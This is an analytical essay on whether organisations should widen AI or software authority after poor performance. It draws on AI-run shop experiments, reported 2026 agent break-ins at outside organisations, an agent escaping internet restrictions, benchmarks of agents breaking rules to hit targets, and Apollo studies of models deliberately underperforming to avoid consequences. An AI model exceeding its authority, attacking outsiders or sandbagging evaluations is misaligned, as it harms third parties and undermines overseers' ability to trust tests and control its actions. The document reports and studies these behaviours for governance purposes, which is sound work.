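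These changes fit the definition of performance-linked expansion because Anthropic gave the first phase's failures as a reason for them. But the expansion was modest, since most of the tools supplied information and people kept control of purchases. The business also grew from one site to four machines in three cities. Anthropic joked that a cynic might doubt the business was ready for international expansion, but it opened the machines in New York and London because staff there felt left out.

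Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which brought in no money. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash. Both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash was a poor substitute for an independent check.

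Results improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considered stricter procedures one of the most effective changes. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which generally made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer. A checklist like this makes an agent use tools it already has, so it addresses poor judgment more than missing access.

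The new model, tools and procedures overlapped, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals, which would have helped profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

Claudius still sometimes went beyond its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it asked an employee to become its security officer and began to negotiate a wage of $10 an hour, below California's minimum. Another employee had to point out that it was not authorised to hire anyone. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

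### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs next gave an agent a whole shop to run. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, run by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000 in rent.

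Andon Labs said it gave an AI a shop to run because running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, according to the launch announcement quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. On that account, the shop is closer to earned autonomy than to a reward for failure, even though it followed the Wall Street Journal episode. The shop is also an experiment. In a blog post quoted by Observer, the founders wrote that they aren't doing it to build a chain of AI-run shops. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, has said it is fine if some parts don't work, because that shows how far away full automation is. A company running this kind of experiment loses much less from a bad result than an ordinary shopkeeper would.

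The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, which also gives Luna's estimate that the shop had to take about $500 a day to break even. Less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, $60,000 of the $100,000 budget was left. Rent would account for $37,500 of the missing $40,000 if Luna had to pay it from that budget, so the fall is a poor measure of how well Luna trades. But Slashdot, quoting an SFGate reporter, adds that sales were far below the cost of running the model.

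Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. When tools break or Luna lacks a capability, it asks a board of people at Andon Labs. The SFGate reporter thought people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. One of the clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

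Luna, an AI store manager, needed human help to dismiss an employee for the first time. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, with guaranteed pay. The weak result led the company to supervise Luna more closely in one case, but the company did not let Luna dismiss people alone.

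Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Mona uses Google's Gemini model. By May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the money went to one-off setup costs, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the café can cover its running costs.

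Mona's purchases are better evidence of poor judgment. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. A bigger budget would have let Mona make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. But the egg order could also have come from missing information, if nobody had given Mona a list of the kitchen's equipment.

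In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list to outsiders for Pion, a platform that lets agents run an organisation with access to email, phones and banking. The company's own shop was still losing money. Andon Labs said Pion would allow many more experiments than it could run itself, so this is another expansion that came after weak results but was not a response to them.

### Four ways to respond to a loss

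The people running these businesses could widen an agent's permissions, make it follow stricter procedures, replace its model or leave it unchanged. Headlines about an agent that failed and then got a bigger job tend to conflate these choices.

| Response | Where it happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wider permissions | Claudius got a browser and could collect payments | Profits rose, but the model and procedures changed too |
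| Stricter procedure | Claudius had to check costs and delivery times | Anthropic rated this among the most effective changes |
| A different model | Claudius moved to Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Profits rose, but the tools and procedures changed too |
| No change | Luna kept its card and its shop | The $100,000 budget was down to $60,000 after five months |

Of these responses, switching to a different model can be the riskiest to misread. Petersson told KTVU that Andon Labs would keep switching Luna to the best model available. If the new model does well, its results are evidence about that model, which takes over a credit card and a shop that the company gave to an earlier one. Leaving an agent alone can also be sensible, since a new shop often loses money at first no matter who runs it.

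### Permissions that grow with experience

Outside these experiments, people seem to give agents more freedom as they use them more. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a steady build-up of trust, but notes that some users may only be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

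The share of users with approvals turned off could also rise because cautious users leave. Suppose 100 people start using an agent and 20 of them turn off approvals. If 50 of the other 80 later give up on it, 20 of the remaining 50 will have approvals off, so the rate doubles to 40 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to rule this out. People whose agents fail badly are also more likely to leave, so the data may be least informative about how users respond to weak results.

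Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a secondary summary of the research, the rate is 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions and about 9 per cent for experienced users. This may be because people who don't approve each step in advance need to intervene when they see something going wrong. They have changed how they supervise, so the approval figures alone would exaggerate how much control they have given up.

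The longest stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026 at the 99.9th percentile, while a typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. The Decoder reports that Anthropic takes this as a sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic develops agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Being able to finish a long task also doesn't show that an agent will stay within its permissions.

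### When unauthorised actions led to restrictions

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic cut back what their agents could do after the agents had acted without authorisation.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, published its investigation as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

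OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

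Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber tests with outside parties and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This pause was broader, covering all other training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

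Nobody could blame these agents' break-ins at other organisations on too little access, whereas a shop that loses money might do better with more tools. The break-ins also harmed outsiders, who could complain to the press and to regulators. Still, the companies withdrew much of the agents' authority only temporarily. Within two months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was selling access to a more capable model.

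### What agents do for a good score

METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. If so, the agents exceeded their authority to get a better result, which is a more direct danger than failing on purpose.

Li, Fung, Weiss and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of pressure in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They wrote 40 scenarios in which an agent has a numerical target for a multi-step task and can reach it more easily by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying data. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions demand a particular result and another in which the agent only has an incentive to achieve it.

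The researchers tested 12 models, which broke the rules in between 1.3 and 71.4 per cent of cases. Nine had rates between 30 and 50 per cent. The scenarios were designed to create a conflict, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer violations. Both versions include a target, so comparing them can't show how many violations would have happened without one. But rates vary so widely between models that choosing a different model could matter more than adjusting the target.

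If an office responds to weak results by giving an AI agent both a tougher target and wider permissions, the agent has more reason to cut corners and more opportunity to do so.

### Whether a model would fail on purpose

If weak results bring more authority, a model that valued authority would have a reason to do badly. To act on that reason, it would have to know that weak results bring authority, expect to benefit, and hide what it was doing. Researchers have tested parts of this by telling models that a high score would have unwelcome consequences.

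Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In one test, a model answering chemistry questions came across company documents stating that any model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed. OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers, and wrote in its reasoning that it did so to stay under the limit.

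This was one of 26 kinds of test for what the researchers call covert actions, which include secretly breaking rules as well as deliberately underperforming. Across all 26, o3 took covert actions 13 per cent of the time and a smaller model, o4-mini, 8.7 per cent. After the researchers trained both models to read and reason about a set of principles against deception before acting, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

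That fall may overstate the effect of the training. The models often noted in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that they behaved better when they thought so. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear in real use. On the other hand, the researchers put the documents about the score limit where the model would find them, and few models in ordinary work will read that doing well would keep them out of use.

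In an earlier Apollo study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. It got 99 per cent right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34 per cent when, according to them, a high score would lead the developers to remove its ability to do arithmetic. Companies had replaced the models used in both studies by late 2026, so the rates can't be carried over to newer ones. A newer model may be less prone to underperforming, or better at recognising when it is being tested.

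None of this shows that a deployed agent has tried to gain authority by failing. In the tests, the model read a clear rule and had to lower a single score. An agent running a shop would have to guess how its owners would react to months of losses and keep to its plan throughout. Luna couldn't keep track of its own attendance policy. An agent might instead pick up the habit without any plan, for example if its training rewarded it for giving up early and asking for more access. That possibility is worth testing, but the trials by Anthropic and Andon Labs were not designed to test it.

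### Release rules that depend on a low score

AI companies already have rules that can allow a model with weak test results to go to more users with fewer restrictions. The companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and require stronger safeguards for models that reach a certain level. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also covers whether models can do AI research.

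A system that does its job badly, as the housing office's software did, usually shouldn't be given more authority. But a model that can't carry out a cyberattack is safer for that reason, so a low score on a test of that ability can support fewer restrictions.

The rule fails if a model scores low because the testers didn't find the right way to bring out the ability or because the model held back. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and the test misses 10 per cent of those 20. Then 82 models get a low score, and 2 of them, or about 2 per cent, are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models hold back and the test misses 10 per cent of the other half, 11 of the 91 low scorers are dangerous, or about 12 per cent. A low score is then much weaker evidence of safety, even though the test is no worse.

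A company can make a low score less useful to a model by requiring stronger safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI took roughly this approach in August 2026. Reuters reported that the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical level for cyberattacks, and that it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. Under such a rule, a low score does not exempt a model from the safeguards unless the testers are also convinced that they have seen its best work.

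## Taking authority back: what makes it hard and which rules help

An organisation that gives a system more authority after a weak result usually assumes that it can take that authority back later, which is the fourth premise of the argument for doing so. Governments have cancelled dozens of automated systems, so this is possible, but it gets harder once the people who used to make the decisions have left.

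*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls on AI tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database, than on tasks like drafting an email. Authority can be hard to take back even when each decision is easy to correct. A housing office can repay an underpaid tenant within a week, but it may need years to rebuild a team that can calculate rent support.

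### Why a worse system can stay

Suppose the housing office is considering letting software decide every award. The handover would cost £2 million, and rebuilding the human service later would cost £8 million. The office plans four years ahead and, to keep the sums simple, ignores interest.

Handing over pays if the software is better than the staff by more than £0.5 million a year, because four years of that gain cover the £2 million. Going back pays only if the software is worse by more than £2 million a year. Between those points, the office does best to keep what it already has.

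| Software compared with staff, per year | Office that still has its staff | Office that has handed over |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million better | Hands over | Keeps the software |
| £0.2 million better | Keeps its staff | Keeps the software |
| £1.5 million worse | Keeps its staff | Keeps the software |
| £2.5 million worse | Keeps its staff | Rebuilds the human service |

Say the office expects the software to be £1 million a year better and hands over authority, but the software turns out to be £1.5 million a year worse. Keeping it for the next four years will cost £6 million and replacing it will cost £8 million, so the office keeps it. The office would not have adopted the software if it had known this. Economists call this kind of dependence on past choices *hysteresis*, and it can happen even if nobody miscalculates or tries to protect their reputation.

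Planning over a shorter period makes the problem worse. A manager who looks two years ahead will rebuild the service only if the software is worse by more than £4 million a year. For a manager who looks eight years ahead, the threshold is £1 million a year.

The result also depends on whose losses the office counts. If £1.2 million of the £1.5 million falls on tenants who receive too little, the software costs the office only £0.3 million a year. An office that considers only its own budget would keep the software even if rebuilding cost £2 million instead of £8 million.

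### Lost staff and lost skill

Rebuilding an office's ability to decide cases is harder than handing decisions to software, partly because experienced caseworkers train new ones. If they have all left, the office must first find someone who still knows the job. Caseworkers who stay may also get worse at the job if they rarely decide cases without software.

Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without the software in roughly the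 three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes over time could still explain the fall. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though there were too few of these to rule out a substantial change.

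A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

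The Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer than the Polish study, but three of its seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones, which the Polish measure included. Both results may therefore be right. Together, they make loss of skill in colonoscopy a reasonable worry but not an established fact.

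In both studies, doctors still examined every patient themselves. A caseworker who has not decided an award for three years has had far less practice, so she may have lost more skill, but neither study tested the effect of a comparable break from practice.

### Results that become law

An office that abolished an override through an internal policy can restore it the same way. In Australian aged care, though, the funding rules are law, so restoring assessors' discretion requires new legislation. A bill to do this has passed only the Senate.

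Contracts can also make it hard to take authority back. If the supplier holds the case records and only its employees understand the software, the office may have to pay for access to its own history before it can take over again. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) requires American federal agencies to include protections against dependence on one supplier in their AI contracts, such as transferring knowledge to the agency or letting it take its data elsewhere. The rule covers contracts that agencies put out for bids at least 180 days after April 2025, and older ones when agencies extend them.

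### No human decisions left to compare

After a few years without human decisions, an office may not know whether returning decisions to staff would help. Suppose its staff made errors in 9 per cent of awards in 2024, and the software makes errors in 11 per cent in 2027. If Parliament has made the benefit rules more complicated since 2024, staff might now make errors in 13 per cent. The office can't tell whether staff would do better than the software, because it hasn't measured staff errors under the new rules.

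Removing the override also removes a warning sign, because managers no longer see how often staff disagree with the software. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that AI can make failures less visible even when a person still signs every decision. The person relies on the software to select and summarise the records, and checking the originals takes longer than approving a well-written draft. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI. These governments may be hiding failures or absorbing them internally, but they may also have fewer failures, so the comparison is weak evidence for the theory.

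### Escalation of commitment

Managers can also refuse to give up a failing system because of what they have already put into it. In the example, the office can't recover the £2 million it spent on handing over, so that money shouldn't affect whether it keeps the software. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether a director is escalating her commitment, because she might keep the software so that the £2 million won't have been wasted, which is escalation, or because rebuilding would cost £8 million, which isn't.

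The classic experiment is in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Some business students, playing an executive, chose which of two company divisions would get $10 million for research, while others read that someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students gave it about $13 million if they had chosen it themselves and about $9 million if they had not. The students and the money were stand-ins for real executives and budgets, but the experiment isolates the effect of personal responsibility because both groups saw the same bad result.

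Software projects often follow a similar course. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed auditors of information systems and estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of projects involved some escalation. The auditors judged projects still under development. A system already in use may differ. It is harder to abandon because people depend on it, but it also produces results that managers can check.

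Staw's result suggests that the decision to keep the wider authority should be made by someone other than the official who approved it. A new official has less reason to defend the old decision, though she will know less about the system and may gain from making her predecessor look bad.

### Duties to stop a failing system

Several existing rules cover what should happen when a system performs badly. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It calls for organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and to decide who is responsible for doing so.

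In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which is binding on US federal agencies. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Decisions about access to public housing and continued eligibility for benefits normally count. Agencies must test such AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. They must also have a plan for AI that performs below an appropriate level, under which they stop using it until it complies with the memorandum.

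Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and reported on its compliance for the 90 still in operation. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified a total of three uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. Some departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

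The deadline did lead agencies to withdraw some AI. But the test was whether they had followed the required procedures, so they may have retired tools that worked well and kept others that work badly. Reclassification can also be legitimate. The two tools Energy reclassified, for example, were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant.

A senior official can also let an agency keep a noncompliant system by waiving a requirement that would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. An agency that has lost the staff who could do the work by hand can make this argument most convincingly, so waivers may be easiest to justify when an agency can't readily return to manual work. Agencies have rarely used them so far, according to FedScoop. The minimum practices do not include keeping enough people to do the work without the AI.

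The EU AI Act gives individual staff more explicit powers. Suppliers of high-risk AI must design it so that the person overseeing it can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system, though the Act qualifies this with "as appropriate and proportionate". High-risk AI includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. An organisation that has reason to think its use of such a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend that use. This duty might not apply to a system that merely does worse than the staff it replaced.

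The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The duties will depend heavily on human oversight, which Green found often fails in practice.

Both M-25-21 and the EU Act exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's income averaging would probably have fallen outside both.

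### Scores that decide in practice

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a score can count as an automated decision when someone else formally decides. In the case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after getting her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise people would have had little protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority.

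The judgment interprets the EU's data protection law and binds courts throughout the EU. With some exceptions, that law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, whether they are made by AI or by simple rules. The restriction doesn't depend on how well the software performs. A person may be able to contest a decision or have a human review it, but the rule doesn't require the organisation to withdraw the software after a year of poor results.

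American guidance on hiring makes a similar distinction. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal staff, told agencies to use more AI in recruitment. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM applied M-25-21 and said that human review alone does not make a use lower risk. If officials examine the applicant's records themselves and base their decision on them, OPM generally does not regard the AI as a principal basis for the decision. If they approve the AI's output without looking at the records, the use counts as high-impact.

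This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because both officials leave the same approval on file. An agency would have to check whether they opened the records, or insert some wrong summaries and see whether anyone noticed.

Australia has no general rule of this kind in force. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024. The framework is still a plan, while Parliament has already given software new powers in disability support.

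### Limits for an AI whose aims are unknown

The rules on poor performance apply only after something has gone wrong. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how to limit an AI's discretion beforehand, when nobody knows whether it shares the aims of the institution using it.

In their model, an official must decide who gets a treatment. She gains 1 point for each person it helps and loses 1 for each person it harms, and untreated people count as zero. She knows what share of each group would benefit but not which people. The AI can use more data to tell them apart. The AI may be aligned, meaning it tries to maximise her score, or misaligned, meaning it tries to minimise it. She can control the AI by fixing the share of each group it treats and restricting the data it sees.

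Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment, and she lets the AI treat 4/9 of the group using any data it likes. An aligned AI treats exactly those who would benefit and gains 4/9 of a point per member of the group, while a misaligned AI treats only people it will harm and loses 4/9. If she halves the quota, the possible gain and loss both fall to 2/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's data is unrestricted, changing quotas to reduce the worst-case loss also reduces the best-case gain by at least as much.

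Restricting the AI's data can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the data let the AI find people who will certainly benefit, but don't let it pick out any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. With a quota of 1/6, an aligned AI still treats only people who benefit, and gains 1/6. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat a group in which one third benefit and two thirds are harmed, which loses 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/3), or 1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

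Whether this is worthwhile depends on how cautious she is. If she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8, the restricted AI is worth 1/36 of a point per person. The unrestricted AI with a quota of 4/9 is worth −1/9, and ignoring the AI is worth zero.

More generally, when treatment would help fewer than half of a group, she should allow data that identify the people who would benefit and may need to restrict data that identify those it would harm. When it would help more than half, the advice reverses.

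Fudenberg and Liang also prove which groups she should leave to the AI. In their example, treatment would help 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As she becomes more cautious, she should stop relying on the AI first for the oldest group, then for the middle group and last for the youngest. So few of the oldest would benefit that treating none of them is already nearly right, and even an aligned AI can add little. Relying on the AI is worth most for groups where the benefits and harms of treatment are almost evenly balanced.

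This does not contradict the radiology proposal, in which software handles the cases it can predict with high confidence and doctors handle the rest. There, the uncertainty was in the software's prediction for one patient, and the software was not working against the doctors. Fudenberg and Liang consider how uncertain the decision is before the AI has assessed anyone, and they worry that the AI may be working against the official.

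With full data, an aligned AI in this model could have gained 4/9 of a point per person. The restricted version is safer but gives up more than 60 per cent of that benefit. Data that are informative in only one direction may also be hard to find. The worst case assumes an AI that knows everything relevant and tries to do harm, which is far more dangerous than housing software with a few bugs. The official decides only once, so the model cannot show when she should withdraw authority after a weak result. Fudenberg and Liang leave a version in which she learns from outcomes to future work.

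### Measuring the system and testing the override

An organisation that wants to be able to withdraw a system's authority needs to know how well the system works, and the supplier shouldn't be the only one checking. The Executive Office of the President says that when an American agency tests the AI it buys, the supplier should not have access to the test data. This makes it harder to tune a system to the test. If an independent audit costs £50 per award, checking 2,000 awards a year costs the housing office £100,000. That is much less than the possible loss of £1.5 million a year, but it could be more than a small office can afford.

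An audit of the software's awards doesn't show what staff would have decided. To find out, the office could assign files at random to three groups. The software would decide alone in one group, staff could override it in another, and staff would decide without it in the last. If error rates are around 10 per cent, the office would need about 3,200 files in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points. Auditing all 9,600 would cost £480,000. Detecting a difference of 4 points would require only about 720 files in each group.

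Some applicants would have their cases decided under whichever arrangement turned out to be worst. This is easier to justify when nobody knows which arrangement that is, and the office could correct any wrong awards the auditors found.

If auditors can work out the right award, they can check the software's figure and the caseworker's figure for the same file, which costs less than a randomised trial. The office needs a trial if the decision affects which outcomes anyone can observe, as with bail, or if staff work harder when their decisions count. The Polish colonoscopy centres had a practical way to run one. Their software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, which kept producing new results for doctors working without it.

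### Narrower authority by default

An organisation could also decide in advance to narrow the system's authority after a weak result unless independent evidence supports keeping it. It would restore the override first and remove further powers only if that didn't help. Waiting for proof of a fault can be dangerous, as it was when MCAS stayed in service after the first crash.

The rule will also take authority from some good systems after an unlucky year. Suppose that, among offices with weak results, the software is £1.5 million a year worse than the staff in some and £1 million a year better in the rest. If staff are still available and switching costs nothing, taking authority back for a year pays when the software is worse in more than 40 per cent of these offices. At 70 per cent, the average gain is £0.75 million per office. At 20 per cent, the average loss is £0.5 million, because most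 of the software was good. The office should therefore correct its audit figures for luck before the rule takes effect.

The rule would also be a mistake where people are known to do worse than the system. For example, switching a patient from automated insulin back to manual dosing after one bad month would probably harm them.

An expiry date can end a system's wider authority even if nobody measures the results. After two years, say, the override returns unless someone makes a case for renewal, so the office no longer has to prove the software is bad before it can act. The American rules on buying AI come close to this, since agencies should set criteria for ending a system's use "where practicable", but they don't have to set a date.

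An expiry date can interrupt a good system just because a report is late. If using the software instead of staff is worth £1 million a year, a three-month delay in renewal costs £250,000. And if the staff have all left by the time the software's authority expires, the office will have to renew it whatever the evidence shows.

### Keeping people who can take over

Retaining some experienced staff makes the other remedies more credible. Suppose that keeping a team during the software's first year would cut the cost of rebuilding the old service from £8 million to £2 million, and that there is a one in four chance the software is £1.5 million a year worse than that service. If it is worse, the office without a team would keep it and lose £6 million over the following four years, because rebuilding would cost more than that. With the team, the office would spend £2 million to go back, saving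 £4 million.

The office has a one in four chance of needing the team, which makes the team worth £1 million to it. If the team costs less than that, the office should keep it. There is a three in four chance that the software will be good enough to keep and the office will have paid for insurance it didn't need.

The team also has to stay in practice. After the software arrived at the Polish centres, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If the software caused the fall in detection, even that much practice did not prevent it. The housing team would have to keep deciding some real awards alone so that the office could still take decisions back from the software. If the software is better, the tenants in those cases will get worse decisions.
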